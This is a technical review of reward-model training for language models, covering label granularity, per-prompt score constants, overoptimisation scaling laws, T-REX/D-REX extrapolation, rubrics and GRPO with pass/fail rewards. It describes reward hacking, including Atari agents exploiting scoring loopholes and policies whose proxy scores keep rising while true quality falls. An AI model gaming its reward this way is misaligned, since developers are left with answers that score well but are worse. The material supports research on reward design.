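Rescaling the rewards has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and usually divides their rewards by the spread within the group. In a group of answers with pass rates of 50%, 95% and 99%, the step from 95% to 99% covers 8% of the reward range if rewards are probabilities and 36% if they are log-odds. Dividing by the spread doesn't change those shares. If the group contained only the 95% and 99% answers, the division would make the gap between them the same for both kinds of reward.

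The choice between probability and log-odds matters when training averages rewards over answers of varying quality. A policy whose answers all have a 95% pass rate has a higher average pass rate than one whose answers have an 80% pass rate half the time and a 99% pass rate the other half (95% against 89.5%), but its average log-odds are slightly lower (2.94 against 2.99). Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, in which case the choice wouldn't matter, because probability and log-odds always give the same order. Their argument holds when a developer samples several answers and keeps the best one.

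A high log-odds score also means only that an answer is nearly certain to pass. A cautious, ordinary answer could score as high as a brilliant one that puts off one rater in twenty. The labels also provide little information about exact values this high, because distinguishing a 99% pass rate from a 99.9% pass rate means distinguishing 10 failures in a thousand from one.

The size of the scores can also depend more on the training procedure than on the raters. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if an ordinal model already puts every training example in its correct interval, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The same holds for a pass/fail classifier that scores every pass above zero and every fail below zero. In either case, training never reaches a best fit, and the scores grow until training stops or a penalty on large values limits them. Afsharrad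 and colleagues added such a penalty to their thresholds.

### What finer grades buy

Finer grades carry more information if people use them consistently, but developers don't always keep that information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's raters graded the strength of their preferences on four levels in the data for Llama 3, and that Meta then merged the two strongest levels and discarded the comparisons graded at the other two.

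Their own method turns each label into a number between 0 and 1 and treats it as the share of people who prefer the first answer. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. The method assumes that the labels equal the true share on average. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, a two-level label should be 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. If raters can also choose a tie, scored as 0.5, the label can be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

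On this account, finer grades only make learning more efficient. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, labels of any fineness give the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward model. To test what happens with limited data, they trained two small models on labels of different fineness and evaluated them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

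| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from the third level, the tie. On pairs like those in the training data, accuracy rose by at most about half a point. The experiment used a larger reward model instead of people to supply the probabilities, and the researchers drew the labels so that their assumption held exactly. The raters in the last section, some of whom gave a 7 out of 7 for doing what was asked, would probably not satisfy that assumption.

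Liu and colleagues also tested whether ties are worth keeping. They kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties from none to three quarters. Accuracy on familiar pairs rose by about one or two points in most cases, but results on RewardBench varied without a clear pattern. Because the number of pairs was fixed, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing training data when a developer discards ties.

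Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two NVIDIA datasets in which people had rated preferences on seven levels. They used three base models and two benchmarks, which gave twelve average scores to compare. The best version of their ordinal method came first in seven, sometimes by a fraction of a point. Another ordinal version came first in one, and one of the older methods in four. The ordinal method's advantage was modest, and less consistent than they claim.

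The ordinal method was clearly better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The figure of about 85% within one level in the paper's introduction comes from validation data.

They also report that the ordinal method made fewer ranking errors than plain Bradley–Terry training, 282 against 433, and that the average error shrank from 3.83 points to 0.50. The error counts can be compared fairly, but the sizes are harder to compare because each model has its own scale, and the penalty on the thresholds would tend to keep the ordinal model's scores small. They also tested shifting labels by one level, much as a strict or lenient rater might. Performance hardly changed even when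 every label was shifted, which they attribute to the learned thresholds.

More rating classes don't always help. In White and colleagues' experiments with simulated ratings, extra classes improved training for a walking robot but worsened it for a four-legged one. When one of the researchers rated a running robot by hand, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, with three training runs for each. With two classes, 20 participants gave ratings faster than comparisons, at about 14 a minute versus about 9.

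Wang and colleagues instead used coarser grades on narrower questions. They argue that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and disagree more when grading a single quality such as conciseness. They had a language model extract principles from people's written comments on answers, each marked as satisfied or not. They dropped the 13.8% marked as partly satisfied, because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.

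They then compared models trained on the same prompts and answers but with different labels. The scores below, on two benchmarks of answer pairs, are for models that grade without reasoning first.

| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley–Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on overall helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no on named principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |

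Pass/fail labels on helpfulness did slightly better than comparisons, but the labels were unusually clean because the researchers used only answers on which all three raters agreed. Naming the principle improved scores more. Part of that gain came from the test, where the researchers gave the model a principle suited to each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the model scored 81.9 and 70.9. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from telling the model which property to judge, which adding more grades would not do.

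### A free constant for every prompt

As the first section explained, comparisons can't fix the overall level of the scores. Developers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged.

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Define a new score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

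r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. If a model scores two poems at 1 and 3 and two pieces of code at 11 and 13, taking ten points off both pieces of code leaves the loss for each pair at about 0.13. Adding more pairs that compare poems with poems or code with code doesn't change this. Wang and colleagues point out that a score of −14.5 from such a model can be interpreted only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

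The constant c(x) does no harm in ordinary policy training. In the formula for the best policy, it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which disappears when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. It also cancels out in methods that compare each answer with the average for its group. But it matters if a developer wants to set one pass mark for all prompts or pick the best answers from a large dataset for training.

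Grades of single answers determine the constant. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows how for regression by splitting the loss into two parts. For several answers to one prompt, the average squared error equals the variance of the errors plus (average score − average grade)². Adding a constant to all the scores changes only the second term, so training moves the average score towards the average grade. Pass/fail classification and ordinal regression also determine the constant, because they compare each answer with a threshold shared by all prompts.

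Another solution, proposed by Sun and colleagues, is to compare answers to different prompts. The difference between the two scores then includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), which no longer cancels. If enough of these comparisons linked all the prompts, only one constant for the whole scale would remain free. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, though raters may find it odd to decide whether a poem is better than a piece of code.

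### Comparing scores across prompts

A constant that the loss leaves free could still be useful, because one network scores every prompt, and what it learns about good answers to one question may carry over to others. Llama 2 offers some evidence of this. Meta trained the reward models on comparisons, yet found that their scores tracked people's ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this more directly. They pooled answers to different prompts, kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest and looked at how people had rated them. Their main pool had 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, each with one person's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six open reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings, selected answers that averaged between 3.20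 and 3.33.

To remove the differences between prompts, the researchers then generated twelve reference answers for each prompt and subtracted their average score from the score of every candidate. This doesn't change the order of the answers to any one prompt. All six models selected worse answers afterwards, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, and the two biggest drops were in models trained on comparisons. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, which the researchers used as judges, also selected worse answers. The averages evidently contained information about which prompts had good answers, although the comparison loss doesn't reward models for learning this.

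Training on the average grade made this information more reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on the same data with three versions of the regression loss. One used each prompt's correct average grade, one shuffled the averages between prompts, and one left the average out. The models trained with correct averages selected answers that people had rated about 0.1 points higher than those the other models selected, in all five repetitions at both sizes. But the models trained without averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size). Most benchmarks measure only this accuracy, so a developer who relied on them would choose the model that selects lower-rated answers.

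They also compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later NVIDIA dataset. At the larger size, regression on the correct averages chose answers that people had rated 0.18 points higher. It is unclear whether this produces better language models. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference.

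The constants aren't a dependable measure of quality either. In HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly differ from one prompt to another, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. A fixed score threshold therefore doesn't transfer well. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the original pool kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

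The spacing of the scores can also vary between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues took ten prompts from a dataset of conversations, generated 100 answers to each and plotted every answer's score against its rank. For most prompts the points strayed well away from a straight diagonal, and how far they strayed depended on the prompt. They call this miscalibration, but even a model that gave every answer the correct probability of passing could show it, for instance on an easy question where nearly all the answers are good. The result is compatible with Meta's finding, because scores can rise with people's ratings on average while their spacing differs from prompt to prompt.

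Balashankar and colleagues propose replacing the score with the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that an answer beats. This removes the free constant and the uneven spacing. It also removes the information that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found useful, since the best of 100 bad answers now scores as high as the best of 100 good ones. The new score can't exceed 1, so an answer that beats all the starting model's answers gets a 1, however much better it is. The researchers estimate the share from 100 answers per prompt. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the estimate is within about 0.14 of the true value, so the estimate can't reliably separate an answer that beats 95% of the starting model's answers from one that beats 99%.

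## Does the score hold for answers better than any that were rated?

A log-odds score can keep rising beyond the best answer anyone has rated, but no rating shows whether it should. If policy training works, it produces answers in that range. Experiments on video games and simulated robots in 2019 gave reason for optimism, because reward models that had learned only from poor play often led to much better play. In experiments on language models, higher scores have usually stopped corresponding to better answers at some point.

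### Beating the best demonstration

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) learns from recordings of a task, called demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested it on eight Atari games. For each game, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent part of the way, recording it at 12 stages.

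The reward model takes four consecutive frames, with the game's score hidden, and outputs a number. These numbers add up to a total for the recording, and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the better recording's total above the worse one's. Twelve recordings are very little data, so in most games the researchers cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from them and ranked the clips in each pair by the recordings they came from. They then trained a new agent for 50 million frames on the learned reward instead of the game's score.

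| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The agent beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

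An agent can score highly even if the learned reward is wrong about good play, so the researchers also compared the learned totals with the true scores of recordings much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five games and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the agent found it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

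Ranking twelve recordings gives 66 pairs with a known winner. If the rater had only passed the top six and failed the rest, 30 of those pairs would have no known winner, including every pair within the top six. A full ranking leaves only the order of recordings better than the best one ranked unknown.

T-REX tolerated ranking errors in about 15% of pairs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When Mechanical Turk workers ranked the Atari recordings, their majority judgments were right between 63% and 88% of the time, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

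A follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for people to rank demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then deliberately makes it worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. On Atari, the share of random actions ranged from 2% to 100%. They assume that more randomness means worse play, so D-REX ranks the resulting recordings from least to most random and passes them to T-REX.

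The reward model therefore learned from play that was mostly worse than the original demonstrations, yet the final policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The gains varied widely. The score rose from 2,216 to 7,220 in Beam Rider but only from 720 to 801 in Seaquest. In Pong it fell from 14 to −9.5, and in Q\*bert the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. An agent can do well in many games just by staying alive, so the researchers also trained an agent on a fixed reward for every time step. D-REX did better than that agent in every game except Pong.

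They also proved that a policy is certain to beat the average demonstration under certain conditions. Suppose the learned reward is never wrong by more than e in any situation, and each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before. The guarantee holds if the average demonstration's total reward falls short of the best possible total by more than 2e/(1 − γ) plus a term for how far the policy's behaviour is from the best possible. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the first term is 2, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would total 100.

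Poor demonstrations make this condition easier to meet, because they leave more room for improvement. But e is the largest error in any situation, including situations that no demonstration reached. The theorem shows that an accurate reward is enough, but it does not explain why a reward learned from poor play would be accurate about good play.

### Demonstrations that are only acceptable

Developers often have unranked examples that somebody accepted. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people who demonstrate a difficult task usually aim for an acceptable result rather than the best one. For example, a novice flying a simulated lunar lander may be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as the lander doesn't crash.

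They describe a demonstrator's standards as a set of costs, each with a threshold, and call behaviour acceptable if every cost is below its threshold. The learner tries to do better than the demonstration on every measured feature, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, without estimating the thresholds. If it succeeds, anyone who accepted the demonstration should accept the learner's behaviour, provided that lowering a feature never raises a cost.

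For each feature k, the learner's shortfall is

max(0, αₖ(learner's value − demonstration's value) + 1)

and the sum over all features is called the subdominance. Suppose both α's are 1 and a demonstration lands 3 units from the pad while rotating at a speed of 2. A learner that lands 1 unit away has no shortfall on distance, because 1 − 3 + 1 is negative. If it rotates at a speed of 1.5, it has a shortfall of 0.5 on rotation, because it is better than the demonstration but not by the full margin.

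With α fixed, a learner that beats a demonstration by the margin on every feature gains nothing by going further, so training concentrates on the demonstrations it hasn't yet clearly beaten, which are the better ones. The learner can end up ahead of all of them, because it has to beat the most precise landing on precision and the smoothest on smoothness. Shah and colleagues report much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing imitation methods, with competitive true scores.

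The method depends on knowing which features matter and that less of each is better. That is a reasonable assumption for landing a spacecraft. For written answers, nobody has a list of such features, so a reward model has to learn them from the ratings.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised hard against a learned score. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of those pairs to train smaller reward models, whose scores they called the proxy reward.

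They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model using the KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under that policy than under the starting model. For best-of-n it is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The researchers called the square root of the KL divergence d and found that two simple formulas in d fitted the gold reward, each with its own α and β.

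| Method | Gold reward | Highest at | Back to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | Twice that distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | About 2.7 times that distance |

The last two columns come from setting the slope of each formula to zero, which gives the peak, and then setting the gold reward to zero. The starting model has a gold reward of zero, so a developer who goes far enough past the peak loses all the gold reward that training gained. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout.

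Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. This is a fairer test than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

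Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any rise in the proxy is noise. The gold reward still rises by the other half, so it never falls as the proxy rises.

The gold reward falls only if the proxy is wrong in a systematic way. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it makes answers worse.

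The experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and its labels. It leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, which the earlier sections suggest can be large.

A similar rise and fall occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by OpenAI's GPT-4 as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the general shape. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the overoptimisation.

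### How far more ratings can take a policy

A developer can collect new ratings as the policy improves and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. They point out that this can't hold for large k. It also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that raters can still tell the newer, better answers apart.

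Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a single set of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so the limit grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by just under 40%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit.

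The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, so comparisons between rated answers give no information about unrated ones. Real reward models do extrapolate to some extent from rated answers to new ones, so the result needed testing.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy reward models with up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a curve in which the gain is proportional to M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The square-root curve had a clearer advantage for the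 larger proxies. The study used no human raters, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested on creative writing whether the more accurate reward model also trains the better policy. The reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote which was better. Some gave only the verdict, and others reasoned in writing first.

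A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes provided the gold labels. At every size tested, the judges that reasoned agreed with it more often than the verdict-only judges did. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy, which kept producing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons.

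More training could also make a judge worse at training a policy. One reasoning judge matched the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. In another comparison, a policy trained with a reasoning judge reached 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size was at 542.

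The case against reasoning judges is weaker than it looks from these figures. The two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split.

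The gold score may also have been a poor guide to story quality late in training. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's policy opened with the same line when their gold score peaked. Readers would be unlikely to give their highest marks to a collection in which nearly every story begins the same way. The gold judge was trained on stories that people wrote for Reddit, and its 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on such stories too.

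Larger judges did help. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, replacing a verdict-only judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak Elo score from 1,488 to 1,719. A better judge can therefore still be useful, but the result shows that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is an unreliable way to find one.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Some reward model errors affect policy training more than others, but average accuracy counts them all equally. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ranking the best answers correctly matters most. They rate each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the starting model's answers that it beats, and assume that the reward model's scores are spread over the same range. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by e^(u/β), as in the last section.

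With β = 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the highest-scoring tenth, and fewer than 1% come from the lower half, so a reward model can rank the lower half completely wrongly with almost no effect. But if it reverses the order of the top tenth, average quality rises to about 0.925 as β shrinks and the optimisation gets stronger, then sinks towards 0.9. With a perfect reward model, it would rise towards 1. If the whole upper half is in reverse order, quality eventually sinks to 0.5, the level of the starting model.

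This reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, without any noise. But the argument assumes that the score depends only on an answer's quality, so that two equally good answers always score the same. This leaves out scoring errors based on length or tone. The formula gives most weight to answers with high scores, whatever their quality, so a bad answer with a high score does more harm than a mix-up between two excellent ones.

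To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone, then compared two answers to the prompt and added or changed criteria to separate them. In one version, the answers came from a good model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In another, they came from a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one medical case, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the answers met that criterion.

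The researchers used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the developer's finished version of that model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubric | General | LMArena | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
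| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

A pair of great answers helped more than a pair of good ones in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Using more pairs helped further, so the number of refinements seems to matter as much as the quality of the answers. Policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may have inflated the scores, but the five rubrics ranked in nearly the same order on a health benchmark based on experts' criteria.

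The rubrics' accuracy fits the theory fairly well. The first rubric agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from the weak base model but only 40.3% of pairs from the finished model. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rubric was worse than guessing. It suggests that good answers often met the same criteria, so the rubric rated them only coarsely. One great pair raised agreement on the stronger answers by 5.5 points, against 1.9 for one good pair. On the weaker answers, the good pair helped more. But four great pairs from one model gave slightly higher agreement on the stronger answers than four from varied models, even though the varied set trained the better policy.

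### Why the games went better

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers defined success. T-REX succeeds if the final agent beats the best demonstration, even if the learned reward has stopped tracking the true score. Gao and colleagues asked whether the learned reward and the true score keep rising together. By that stricter standard, T-REX's rewards for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero also failed. The language model policies also improved before they got worse, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have reported a success.

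Weaker optimisation doesn't explain the results in the games. T-REX trained its agents for 50 million frames with no penalty for moving away from the demonstrations. A function kept each frame's reward between 0 and 1, but the total for a long game could still far exceed that of any demonstration. Strong optimisation exposes errors in a reward, so most of the game rewards apparently had few that mattered.

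A more likely explanation is that the true reward was simple. The simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible, so whatever separated a slow run from a slower one probably also separated a fast run from a slow one. In many of the games, an agent could beat the demonstrations by collecting more of the rewards that the reward model had already learned to recognise. Hero, where T-REX scored nothing, was one of the more complex games, according to the researchers. Adding more of the same features does not usually turn a mediocre medical answer into an excellent one. Length, detail and confidence may distinguish a fair answer from a poor one but then stop helping, or start to do harm, and a reward model trained only on poor and fair answers has no data that would show this.

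The spread of the examples matters too, but isn't enough on its own. D-REX widened the range only downwards, with deliberately bad play, and that was enough where the same features mattered at every level of quality. For language models, the useful examples seem to be at the top of the range, and these are hard to get. A model rarely produces answers much better than its usual ones, and answers borrowed from a stronger model may differ in superficial ways that the reward model learns instead of quality. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 borrowed answers to the training data of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, it guided the policy no better. Other teams have succeeded with borrowed answers, but they used as many as 20 million examples.

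None of these experiments varied the simplicity of the task, the spread of the examples and the strength of the optimisation separately, so we have to judge how much each one matters. For chatbots, the safest course is probably to have people rate the answers that currently score highest, because further training will produce more of them.

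## What does training on pass and fail labels reward once most answers pass?

Developers can also train a policy directly on pass and fail labels, without a reward model that might extrapolate beyond them. To compare methods for doing this, suppose a model's answers to a question are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in quality, and a perfectly consistent rater passes anything from 5 upward. The average quality is 5, and half the answers pass. An answer of quality 9 gets the same reward as a 6, and the training method determines how each affects the policy.

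### Imitating the answers that passed

The simplest method collects the passing answers and trains the model to produce more like them. If the model copies them perfectly, its answers are spread evenly from 5 to 10, and their average quality rises to 7.5. Every answer passes from the second round on, so the developer keeps them all and trains the model to do what it already does, which leaves the average at 7.5.

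Training on pass and fail labels improves a model's answers only by removing failures. Answers that would score a 9 are no more common among the passing answers than they were at the start, so if most of the model's passing answers barely passed before training, most still will afterwards.

Mendi and Bent (2026) found a similar limit in *Why2Speak*. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. They trained it on cases where its own reasoning had already led to the right decision. The model kept reasoning but got no better at the task, which they attributed to training on examples it could already handle. The training adjusted only the final decision and not the reasoning before it, so it wasn't a full test of imitation.

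### Eight answers to one question

GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt rather than training the model to copy example answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If seven of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331:

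pass: (1 − 0.875)/0.331 ≈ +0.38

fail: (0 − 0.875)/0.331 ≈ −2.65

An answer of quality 5.1 that barely passes and an excellent answer of quality 9.8 both get an advantage of +0.38. If all eight answers pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if the answers range in quality from 5 to 10.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for a group with pass/fail rewards is the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a contrast between the average pass and the average fail. The update therefore moves the policy towards whatever the passes have in common and the fails lack. It never compares one pass with another, but quality can still rise above the pass mark as a side effect. If the passes are better organised than the fails, for example, the policy's answers may become better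 organised than a pass requires.

These updates also become rarer as the model improves. If each answer passes with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same label with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this happens about 66% of the time at a pass rate of 95% and 92% of the time at a pass rate of 99%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on each. They estimate that 44% of the problems would give no signal in groups of eight, and 17% would give none even in groups of 64.

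Training logs show similar figures. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on maths problems in which every answer in the group got the same reward in 59% of steps, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that accuracy and loss curves can look stable while this happens. But many of these groups were unanimous because every answer failed. In Nie, Wu and colleagues' *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 69% of the logged groups were unanimous, and only 14.5% were all passes. For a chatbot that satisfies most of its raters, most unanimous groups would be all passes.

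Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets the fading signal. With large groups, it changes the objective from the pass rate p to 2 arcsin √p, which rises more steeply near 100%. Raising the pass rate from 95% to 99% then adds 0.39 times as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 80%, compared with 0.13 times without the division. At a pass rate of 95%, groups of eight get only about half of this boost, because many of them contain no failures.

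Developers have two common remedies for groups whose answers all pass or all fail. A method called DAPO discards these groups and draws more prompts until it has enough mixed groups, which moves training away from questions that the model always passes. Nie and colleagues instead give every pass +1 and every fail −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. On grade-school maths problems with groups of four, their model reached 73.8% accuracy, against 28.4% with the usual group comparison. With groups of eight, the results were much closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%.

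Neither remedy ranks one passing answer above another. When every answer in a group passes, the +1s raise the probability of whichever answers the model happened to sample. If the model always passes, these increases cancel out on average, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. The maths experiments couldn't show that the lack of ranking is a weakness, because they counted answers only as right or wrong.

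*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that if developers penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, only that penalty changes the policy when every answer in a group gets the same label. When every answer passes, the penalty therefore pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which failed more often.

### Which passing answers become more common

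*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers scores equally well on the training objective, including always giving the same one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that, with the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so two passing answers keep their old ratio. In the running example, a penalty strength β of 0.1 gives an average quality of 7.5, the same as imitation. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the unchanged ratio with a proof that splits the penalty into one part for changing the pass rate and further parts for changing the mix within the passes and within the fails. Shifting probability from bare passes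 to excellent ones therefore incurs a penalty without earning any extra reward.

These results describe the best possible policy, which training may never reach. During training, a more common passing answer can crowd out a better one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy that assigns each answer a number, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. When the answers share no features, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

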